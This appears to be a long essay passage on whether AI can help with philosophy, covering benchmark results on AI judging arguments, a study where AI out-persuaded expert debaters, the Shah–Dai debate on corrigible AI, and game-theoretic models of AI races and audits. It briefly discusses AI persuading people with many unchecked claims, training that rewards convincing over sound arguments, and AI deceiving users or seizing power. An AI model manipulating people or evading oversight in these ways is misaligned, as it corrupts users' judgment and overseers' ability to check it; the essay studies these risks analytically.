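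*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, uses Williamson's view of philosophy to argue that AI could automate it along with the sciences. Williamson thinks philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers rather than through rare visionary leaps, so many copies of an AI could work on it at once. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai asked in reply why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well than they understand the nature of mathematics or physics, and why AI has improved so much less at it. Another commenter suggested the reason is that geometers can define points and lines and then get on with their proofs, while philosophers also have to ask how people form concepts.

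### How well AI does so far

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and has continued to do so in 2026. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, so developers can reward correct proofs automatically and readers don't have to trust the author. Philosophical conclusions can't be checked this way, but people may still be able to judge the arguments. For instance, nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents largely agree on which objections to it are serious.

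Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a test on this idea. They collected 442 short texts defending positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, and 951 critiques of those texts, some written by people and some by language models. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people rated some. The team then asked AI models to rate the same critiques.

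One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes. A better critique is that the moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and praised its precision.

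To compare models, the researchers checked how often each one ranked two critiques of the same position in a different order from Cooper, counting a mistake more heavily when Cooper's ratings were further apart. A perfect score was 0, and random ratings scored 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best with 0.080, a little less than half the score for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better, which gives some support to the idea that philosophical skill improves along with other abilities. The researchers had thought it might not, since training a model to please its users or avoid controversy could make it a worse judge of arguments.

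But letting a model reason at length before answering, which helps a great deal in mathematics, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If they're right, this counts against the simplest version of the argument from Williamson and against Shulman's plan.

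These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and today's may do much better. A model could also have earned some of its score by recognizing style, because the critiques written by models were mostly weak and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Finally, the score measures agreement with Cooper, so an AI that had become a better philosopher than Cooper would lose points whenever it noticed something she had missed. The test therefore can't show when AI has surpassed its graders.

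Other tests have similar limits. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions related to Newcomb's problem to measure how similarly two AI systems think. Some questions test ability, such as whether someone about to face a version of the problem with transparent boxes should put on a sleep mask first. Others only record an attitude, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a game where each player is tempted to betray the other. Two systems that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. Much higher agreement would show that two systems think alike, but they could still both be wrong. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has one task that tests how well models understand theories of law and another that tests how well they apply those theories in legal reasoning. A good judge needs both skills,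 but someone can have them without knowing which theory is correct.

A computer could check the logic of a formal proof in moral philosophy, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. In one informal trial, a blogger asked Claude for new proofs that certain attractive principles can't all be true together, and got three. The blogger found two of them uninteresting and thought the third proved something obvious. A commenter then noticed that one of the third proof's assumptions was unnecessary. Three attempts are little evidence of what AI can do, and better prompts or newer models might have produced something useful.

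### When people can't tell a good argument from a persuasive one

Training methods that rely on human graders reward whatever the graders approve of. If graders can't distinguish a sound philosophical argument from one that is merely convincing, training will favor whichever kind is easier to produce. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human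 persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people about 8 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, while AI moved them about 13. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practicing with the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better, but AI still beat them by 4 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

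The short messages seem to have mattered because they left room for fewer claims. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader gave them false information, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

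AI could also change what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and conversations with AI raised it by 21 pence.

The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. So a single conversation probably doesn't corrupt anyone's values for long. The study didn't measure the effect of years of daily conversation with the same assistant.

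The researchers also told the AI to persuade, and they tested policies and donations, not philosophy. For Dai's purposes, the results are stronger evidence about deliberate manipulation than about a helpful assistant that misleads people by accident. Philosophy could be worse, because a fact-checker can look up a claim about housing costs but not whether copies of a person are the same person. The experiment with shorter messages also suggests that people who use AI to think about philosophy could take a simple precaution by having it present one argument at a time and stop after each.

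### Shah and Dai on the careful overseer

The most thorough debate about leaving philosophy to corrigible AI is the 2019 exchange between Rohin Shah and Dai under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah was very uncertain, by his own account, but hopeful that people would solve alignment and that enough of AI's overseers would care about philosophical questions to get them right eventually. When Dai brought up value corruption, Shah treated deliberate manipulation as an incentive problem suited to policy work. He worried less about accidental corruption, because he thought overseers who cared about philosophy would think of the danger, as some people already do, and tell the AI about it. A corrigible AI would then take care not to change their values.

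Dai answered that competition makes this difficult. Companies that sell AI have to give customers what they want, so millions of ordinary users would have to be careful too. Shah hoped that the overseers would hold most of the power and that governments would stop users from seriously harming everyone else, but agreed that having that much power could corrupt the overseers.

The two also disagreed about what an AI should do when its questions might change its overseer's values. Shah thought the overseer could have come up with the same questions unaided, so the danger didn't really come from AI. The AI could hold back any risky questions while it helped develop a theory of value corruption. But the AI would then have to guess which questions are risky before the theory exists. This approach also depends on having time to wait, whereas Dai was imagining a fast-moving world in which an AI has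 a lot to ask.

Shah then asked why the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't work out metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't be much help either.

Shah saw two ways to read this. Dai could mean that AI won't be able to help if metaphilosophy is very hard. That may be so, but it would be true whether or not anyone worked on the problem beforehand, so it isn't a reason to start now. Or Dai could mean that AI won't be able to help unless people have tried to solve the problem themselves. Shah thought this was false. The only argument for it he could think of was that an AI might conclude from the neglect that people didn't care about metaphilosophy, but people could tell it that they did care and had been busy with something more urgent.

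On the first reading, metaphilosophy may well be too hard for AI to help with, but Shah is right that this doesn't support working on it now. The second reading fails as stated, though a weaker version holds up. Later in the exchange, Dai asked how people could know whether an AI that seemed to be helping them with philosophy was really helping or was pushing them "off the rails". People's ability to check an AI's philosophical work depends on what they have worked out beforehand, even if the AI's own abilities don't. This is a good reason to study how to recognize philosophical progress before relying on AI for it. That is a smaller task than solving metaphilosophy, and a few dozen people might reasonably attempt it.

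Dai also feared that AI would speed up technology more than wisdom. Shah replied that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have anyway. He could imagine AI doing the opposite, because people are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement, and because AI can learn from the many philosophical texts on the internet. Dai guessed that there was at least ten times as much scientific and technical writing. More importantly, experiments can reveal AI's mistakes in science, so developers can push it much harder there without going wrong unnoticed. Customers may also pay more for technical skill than for philosophical skill, in which case companies will work more on technical skill.

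The answer depends partly on how one measures the gap. Suppose new technology raises ten hard philosophical questions a decade, and society answers two of them. If AI makes both processes ten times faster, the share of questions answered is still one in five, but the backlog grows by 80 a decade instead of 8. If AI makes philosophy twenty times faster and technology ten times faster, the share answered doubles, but the backlog still grows by 60 a decade. So even if AI speeds up philosophy more than technology, as Shah thought possible, people could face more unanswered questions at once than they do now. How much that matters depends on whether the questions can go unanswered without harm or each new technology forces a decision.

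Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism, and took it out of the newsletter item he was writing about Dai's post. Humans developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, and Shah agreed that it was risky to count on AI developing it the same way. Neither Shah nor Dai showed that AI can't help with philosophy.

### What it would take to wait

If AI can't safely settle these questions soon, people could postpone the decisions that depend on them. The long reflection is the most ambitious way to do this. Dai, who believes he got the idea from an interview with William MacAskill, places it after humanity has AI but before it settles space. This timing would let AI help with the thinking and perhaps help keep people safe while they did it.

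The reflection would also require an institution unlike any that has existed. It would have to stop every group capable of leaving Earth or building a forbidden technology, and keep doing so for longer than any government has lasted. It would have to protect people who disagreed with it, since the purpose is to find out who is wrong, and it would need a way to decide when to stop. An authority strong enough to hold everyone back for centuries could also impose its founders' values on everyone, which is what the reflection is meant to prevent.

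A less demanding approach is to let technology advance but avoid irreversible answers to philosophical questions. A commenter on Dai's argument proposed letting different communities settle these questions differently and change their minds over time, as people do over their lives. The commenter accepted that this would forgo enormous benefits to avoid enormous mistakes. Another noted that if everyone decides how to use their own share of the world's resources, people may be horrified by what others do with theirs.

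Suppose one community wants to create millions of digital minds for work that would make them miserable if they can feel. Its neighbors can't treat this as a local matter without deciding that the minds don't suffer, or that their suffering is nobody else's business. Keeping options open therefore requires a court, or something like one, to rule on which acts are irreversible or intolerable, and some of its rulings would depend on unsolved philosophy. Still, the court would have to answer far fewer questions than someone drafting a charter for the whole future. In its interview with Dai, Forethought discussed whether a good future needs philosophical agreement at all, or whether well-designed institutions are enough.

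Some choices can't stay open for long, whatever the institutions do. The first AI systems that people rely on for advice will probably help design and train their successors. If those first systems have a mistaken idea of what counts as a good reason, later ones may inherit it, even though nobody decided to make it permanent.

Wei Dai would prefer to delay AI itself. Dai thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people probably won't be able to reduce all the serious risks to an acceptable level, even leaving aside the danger that AI seizes power. For example, protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, which philosophers have long struggled to explain. The pause would be much shorter than a long reflection, but people would have to manage it without help from advanced AI. Governments would have to agree in advance on which systems to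 forbid and what would end the pause. They would also have to inspect one another's data centers and keep to the agreement through many changes of leadership, while the chips and methods needed to break it became cheaper.

One of Dai's critics objects to this last part. He thinks Dai states the problem too broadly for anyone ever to solve it, and fears that people will use the lack of a solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as AI pauses, without showing why the problem needs solving. He suspects that politics and modest philosophical progress could together secure 80 to 90% of the future's possible value, partly through deals in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Someone replied that a sensible plan should include at least one person working on metaphilosophy full-time, in case everyone else is judging the existing plan by bad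 standards. The critic more or less agreed, but funding one researcher is a much smaller step than stopping AI for decades.

The critic is right that "wait until metaphilosophy is solved" is a bad rule. But if the problem can't be solved, the rule's own logic is a reason not to wait. If the society with the charter still had only a 60% chance of being right after a century of study, it would have risked war in the meantime and gained nothing. The case for a pause holds only if the problems are too hard to solve before AI arrives but easy enough that a few more decades would make a real difference. The record of academic philosophy supports the first condition more than the second.

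A pause with a more modest goal would avoid the problem. Governments could, for instance, hold back the most powerful systems until philosophers from rival traditions could reliably find errors that researchers had planted in an AI's arguments. Passing such a test wouldn't show that anyone had solved philosophy, but people could pass or fail it. If the pause also had a fixed expiry date, governments would have to argue for any extension.

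How much a pause achieved would also depend on how many people worked on these problems during it. With 5 to 30 people, a 30-year pause would yield between 150 and 900 person-years of work. A hundred people could do 900 person-years in nine years. Some ideas take time however many people look for them, so more people aren't a perfect substitute for more years. But hiring more philosophers would be far easier than extending a worldwide pause by two decades.

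## Why separate actors take less care than they would together

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays for safety and gets the whole benefit. In reality, many separate companies and governments make decisions about AI, and each may want the world to be more careful but still have reasons to be less careful itself. Jones thinks AI companies' actions affect outsiders so strongly that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that some other arrangement would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. He leaves open which policies would achieve this.

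### Paying for other people's safety

Safety from extinction is a public good, so a government that counts only its own citizens will undervalue it. Jones's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the model, the best safety budget is zero when the effectiveness of spending (ξ), multiplied by the number of years available (T) and by willingness to pay, is below 1. At his baseline the product is 3.

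Now divide his society into n states of equal size and wealth. Jones doesn't take this step, and it requires some assumptions. The danger threatens every state equally, their safety budgets add up, each state cares only about its own citizens, and each sets its budget without bargaining, taking the others' budgets as given. A state then pays the full cost of every dollar it spends but counts only 1/n of the lives that the dollar protects. It spends nothing if

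ξ × T × willingness to pay ÷ n < 1

Under an approximation, the left side falls to 1 with three states, so no state has a reason to spend anything. Jones's exact expression puts the threshold at about 4.2 states, so four states would still spend a little and five would spend nothing.

| Number of equal states | Share of GDP each would spend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% |
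| 5 or more | 0% |

Under these assumptions, all five states would be better off if they agreed to spend 15.8% each. None of them would do it alone.

The budgets in the table, like Jones's own, are too large because they count only one year's cost. With all ten years included, even a single state would spend nothing. But the division by n doesn't depend on his curve. For the United States as a whole, an extra billion dollars for safety is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million. If the country were five separate states, each would need a reduction of 1 in 660,000 to justify spending the same billion.

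Real states differ greatly in population, so the problem is much smaller for the largest ones. If a generous American government valued the lives of the 7.9 billion people abroad at $1 million each, it would spend $1 billion to reduce the risk by about 1 in 11 million. An American government that counted only its own citizens would require a reduction only about three times as large. New Zealand, with some 5 million people, would require 1 in 50,000. Free-riding therefore explains well why small countries leave AI safety to others, but it is a poor excuse for the United States or China, whose own losses would justify substantial spending even without a treaty.

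Companies have much less at stake than large states do. If a developer's owners stand to lose $1 trillion, the extra billion is worth it to them only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 1 in 1,000. The developer's managers and staff would also die in an extinction, and some of them worry about it a great deal, but 10,000 lives at $10 million each add only $100 billion to what the developer could lose. A small group of developers with large stakes will take some care for selfish reasons, but they will tend to stop far short of what a government would want.

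Liability could narrow this gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause, but it works less well as the harm gets larger. A launch with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected cost is $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has a reason to inspect the precautions before an accident. But nobody could collect damages or insurance after human extinction, so liability helps prevent extinction mainly to the extent that the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents, which companies survive and have to pay for.

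Jones asks whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. If half of the hyperscalers' nearly $700 billion in capital spending for 2026 went on chips, a 1% tax would raise $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion the world may now spend on AI safety each year. The tax would also make computing power slightly more expensive for everyone who wants to build powerful AI. However, careful and careless developers would pay the same tax per chip, and companies could build their data centers where there was no tax. A government that considered only the benefits to its own citizens would also set the rate too low, so a chip tax works best when the main chip-buying countries adopt it together.

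### Racing

Free-riders leave safety to others, whereas racers skip precautions they would like to take because precautions take time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which one company shortens its safety tests to launch earlier, and its competitors do the same to keep up. They all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, with roughly the same market positions as before.

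*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

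Take the case where no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since it matters who wins only if the AI works. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

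s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. The risk rises with more teams because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety, while the cut improves its chances of winning as much as before. Halving enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk with two teams but still leaves it at 60% with five.

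The teams behave differently when they know more about one another. The table gives the results of the model's formulas for the same cases, with μ set to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

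Teams that know they are weak have a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival just behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that their model was always safest when teams knew neither their own capability nor their rivals'. More intuitively, risk also falls when capability matters more than cutting corners (a high μ) and when teams dislike each other less. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger.

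The model is more useful for showing which changes raise the danger than for estimating how large the danger is, so the 50% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. In the model, each team makes one choice, can't respond to the others or make a deal with them, and can't become safer without becoming slower. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more useful, and a company that frightens its customers may lose the race for that reason.

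Later models support some of these results and complicate others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which agrees with the earlier result about the number of teams. The paper also summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. This is probably because firms that interact repeatedly can respond when a rival speeds up, but only if they notice. Teams that choose only once can't respond to a rival, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble.

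*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a terrible disaster may not stop every competitor from racing, because a catastrophe that everyone would share cancels out of each one's decision. For example, two companies could each launch a system this year with a 10% chance of ending civilization, and each expects the other to launch if it holds back. Waiting leaves the risk at 10% and gives the rival the prize. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the choice, because each company faces the same 10% risk either way.

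The argument holds only if waiting makes no difference to the risk. If there is an even chance that the rival would wait too, holding back lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. The size also matters if two launches are more dangerous than one. A company that says "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore making a factual claim about its rivals. It could check the claim by asking them, but it has a commercial reason to believe it without checking. Governments may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

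People also seem to take more risks in a race game when they fall behind. Players act as companies and choose each round between safe development, which moves them one step forward at a cost, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps but adds to the risk of a setback. They don't know in advance how many rounds the race will last. The leader at the end wins a prize, and only the winner faces the risk it has built up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. They did so even though they would bear any setback themselves, so the result doesn't depend on passing harm on to others. A short game is weak evidence about what a board of directors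 would do with a real company.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Jones assumes that money spent on safety always lowers the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how a race can reverse this effect. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. They learn more about it over time, and in each period they can wait, use a weaker version they understand fairly well, or use the most powerful version they can build. A disaster harms both states.

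In an example with enmity at 0.3, one state starts with a lead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt, both states always use it. If the risk is above about 20%, they are much more cautious. Neither uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that makes the technology safer can therefore make disaster more likely. With the example's other settings unchanged, lowering the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, because both states are already using the most powerful version. Lowering the risk per attempt from 16% to 8% brings the overall risk down to about 9%.

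These figures generously assume that the states settle on the least risky pattern of behavior available to them, and they come from one set of made-up parameters. But the mechanism is plausible, since drivers with better brakes sometimes go faster. For AI, much depends on whether developers are now holding back their most dangerous systems. If a company would launch its best model whatever the risk, making the model safer can only help. But if fear of an accident is the only thing keeping a technology out of use, a partial fix could do harm. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had refrained from fielding.

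The paper also finds that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be patient. The most dangerous state is behind but still close enough to win by taking risks, especially if it would hate to lose. Helping a laggard could therefore make it more careful, or it could bring the laggard close enough for risk-taking to pay off. Stafford and colleagues prefer to reduce enmity, which never makes the race more dangerous in their model.

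An agreement can also end a race if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. In the two-team case with e and μ at 1, such an agreement would benefit both teams. Without one, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a one in four chance of ending up with a working AI of its own. If both agree to full safety, each team's chance rises to one in two.

They would still be tempted to cheat. A team that secretly cuts its safety to about 0.82 raises its chance of success from 50% to about 54%, while its honest rival's chance falls to about 33%. The gain is small, so the inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. If inspectors caught half of all cheats and the penalty were a tenth of the value of a working AI, cheating would leave a team worse off on average. Real rivals may gain much more from cheating than these teams, and might need stricter inspections.

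Inspectors could also reduce the conflict between the two findings about information by reporting only whether each developer took the agreed precautions. Rivals would then know enough to keep restraining themselves, but not who is ahead or by how much. This would be difficult in practice, since an inspector who examines an AI's safety usually learns something about its capabilities.

Some agreements might not need an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact holds if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. It is less reliable when technological leadership is very valuable, because it can then prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

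### The least careful actor

Even without a race, the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will act recklessly. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of taking a reckless step, such as launching a powerful system before anyone has tested it properly. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each developer would have to lower its own chance to about 0.5%. A reckless step doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the system may be harmless or other people may contain it.

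This can happen even when every developer is honest and well-intentioned. Ten companies can study the same system and disagree about whether it is safe, and the most optimistic one launches it. If that company is wrong, the others' better judgment doesn't help much.

Real developers' decisions are correlated, which changes the result. If all ten always acted alike, the chance of a reckless step would be 5%, but all ten would take it together. In a less extreme case, the industry behaves well 90% of the time, but in the other 10% it becomes desperate and each developer has a 50% chance of acting recklessly. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, and the chance that at least one acts recklessly is about 10%. But in the desperate periods about five do so at once, which could be much harder to contain than a single accident.

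So correlation makes trouble rarer but larger. It can come from sharing a market, copying one another's safety methods, or relying on the same advisers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the race game described above and chose more extreme policies than people did. If company boards took advice from such models, many boards might hold back or gamble at the same time.

Racing produces a worse kind of correlation. When one developer's reckless launch pushes the others to hurry, each reckless launch raises the chance of another above 5%. This correlation increases the total number of reckless launches instead of just bunching them together.

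The most direct remedy is to have fewer developers. If three independent developers each have a 5% chance of taking a reckless step, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Computing costs already keep the number of frontier developers small, since few organizations can match the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. This protection weakens as the same capability becomes cheaper, or if someone steals or publishes a powerful model. Having few developers also gives a few people a great deal of power. Wei Dai fears that advanced AI may favor such concentration anyway, and that the problem may have no good solution. Merging every project into one would remove the race, but nobody outside the project could compete with it if its leaders became careless or tyrannical.

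Independent audits can reduce the danger without reducing the number of developers, provided that they reach the developers most likely to act recklessly. Consider nine developers with a 1% chance of acting recklessly and a tenth with a 30% chance. The average is below 5%, but the chance that at least one acts recklessly is about 36%. If audits eliminated the risk from the nine careful developers, that chance would fall only to 30%. If they instead reduced the tenth developer's risk to 5%, it would fall to about 13%.

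A voluntary audit scheme is likely to attract the companies that need it least, because those with good precautions have the most to gain from showing them to an auditor. It may still help develop auditing methods. To catch the least careful developer, somebody has to be able to inspect it without its consent and stop a launch if the inspection goes badly. Governments could enforce this by controlling access to chips, since a developer that can't buy or rent enough chips can't train the largest models. Governments could make large chip sales conditional on audits, and the sellers would then know which companies had to be inspected.

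### Problems that nobody in charge can see

Auditors, courts and treaties can deal only with dangers that people have recognized. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Dai, is about the dangers they haven't. A problem is legible if company leaders and policy-makers find it obvious or can understand it, so they are unlikely to allow a launch while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that leaders will go ahead even though nobody has solved it. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

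When readers asked for examples, he said legible problems are easy to name. Most AI companies would hesitate to release a model that helped terrorists build biological weapons or said it wanted to cause human extinction. He left illegible examples out of the post because most readers would not understand them or would decide they weren't real problems. A follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, lists several, including the philosophical competence of AI, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking proper precautions, and people's tendency to overlook risks when they are trying to do good.

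Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to launching more powerful AI, which brings the launch forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Work on highly legible problems may therefore do little good, or even harm. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, and that this is almost as good as solving them. Solving an illegible problem is less promising, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see.

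Suppose the visible problems need ten years of work and the hidden ones need fifteen, with separate teams working on each. A company that waits only for the visible problems will launch in year ten, with five years of work on the hidden ones still to do. Doubling the speed of work on the visible problems moves the launch to year five and leaves ten years of work on the hidden ones. If somebody makes the hidden problems visible, the company waits until year fifteen.

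If competition forces the company in the example to launch in year four whatever happens, faster work solves 80% of the visible problems instead of 40% and takes no time away from the hidden ones. One commenter doubted that leaders would stop for a visible problem, an idea he called "the halt assumption". He pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competition to push leaders into launching a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

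Dai replied to a similar objection that, in that case, his argument applies only to problems that would delay a launch. His reasoning then still holds, but its conclusion is much narrower, because if hardly any safety problem would delay a launch, hardly any safety research is harmful in the way he describes. The evidence on racing therefore counts against Dai's worry about safety work, though it makes the overall situation look worse.

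Another commenter said the model was far too simple, citing Dai's own example of feeling uneasy on learning that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was poor. Without Carlsmith, he argued, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. He also disputed Dai's assumption that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, saying that researchers often make the most progress on a problem just as it becomes visible, because they can finally run experiments on it.

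Another commenter found the argument suspicious because it tells people not to do something good in case others react badly. Dai answered that capability researchers could defend themselves in the same way, since they too are building something useful and trusting others to handle safety. The commenter thought capability research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. He was less worried about false confidence than about bad fixes. He thought the methods people use on visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and his main example was training models on human ratings. The objection about halting doesn't apply to that concern, because it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to wait.

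One reader suggested in reply that many safety researchers expect today's obscure problems to become obvious as AI improves, and want to have solutions ready by then. This plan is reasonable for problems that cause visible failures, such as an AI that deceives its users, but much less reasonable for mistakes about consciousness or value, which may never produce a failure that anyone notices.

Separate actors have particular trouble with hidden problems. A company that spends a year on a danger its customers can't see falls a year behind its rivals and gets no credit. It also can't easily persuade the rivals to do the same, because an agreement has to specify what both sides will check. Companies that agree on a problem can at least bargain about it.

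Concern for status makes hidden problems even harder to raise. Dai has argued that offense is about status, so people can hardly deliver strong criticism without offending someone, and telling colleagues that their research may be hastening a disaster is very strong criticism. Dai also fears that if a movement formed around the problems he cares about, its members' livelihoods and standing would come to depend on having good solutions, and they would become overconfident about the solutions they had. He wants any such movement to say early on that some of the problems may not be solvable in time without a long pause. The same worry applies to critics, since someone known for warning that a problem is neglected could lose standing if it turns out to be minor.

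Funders could offset some of this by paying people to find and explain neglected dangers, separately from those who work on known ones. Auditors could ask developers which risks they have not examined, as well as whether they passed the usual tests. Neither measure would guarantee that anyone listened. Dai writes in the follow-up post that it is hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all the problems on his list legible to the people who matter. He sees one possible source of hope in future AI advisers, which might understand the problems and explain them to leaders. But many of the problems are philosophical, so this would work only if the advisers were good at philosophy, and making AI good at philosophy is one of the unsolved problems on his list.

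## What earlier dangerous technologies show about collective care

Companies and states acting separately had incentives to neglect safety long before AI, and people have sometimes overcome those incentives. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which nobody owned, yet nearly every country gave them up. How much hope this offers for AI depends on why they did.

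Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats safety as a good that a society can undersupply. Markets supply it well when customers bear the danger and can see it. For example, after three crashes within a year, sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. Nielsen calls this kind of feedback a safety loop. It works badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos. People then have to create the loop themselves, through means such as laws and treaties.

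The table compares five cases in which people tried to do something like this.

| Case | At stake | Who saw the danger | Who bore the cost | Spent or given up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | All life on Earth | A few physicists building the bomb | The bomb project | Some of the physicists' time | They ruled it out, and the test went ahead |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | New diseases of unknown severity | Biologists in the field | The same biologists | Seven months without certain experiments, then stricter laboratories | No known outbreak |
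| Ozone, from 1974 | Skin cancer and damaged crops worldwide | Atmospheric chemists | Industry, its customers and richer governments | $4.49 billion in approved grants, plus industry's own costs | Countries phased out 99.5% of the chemicals |
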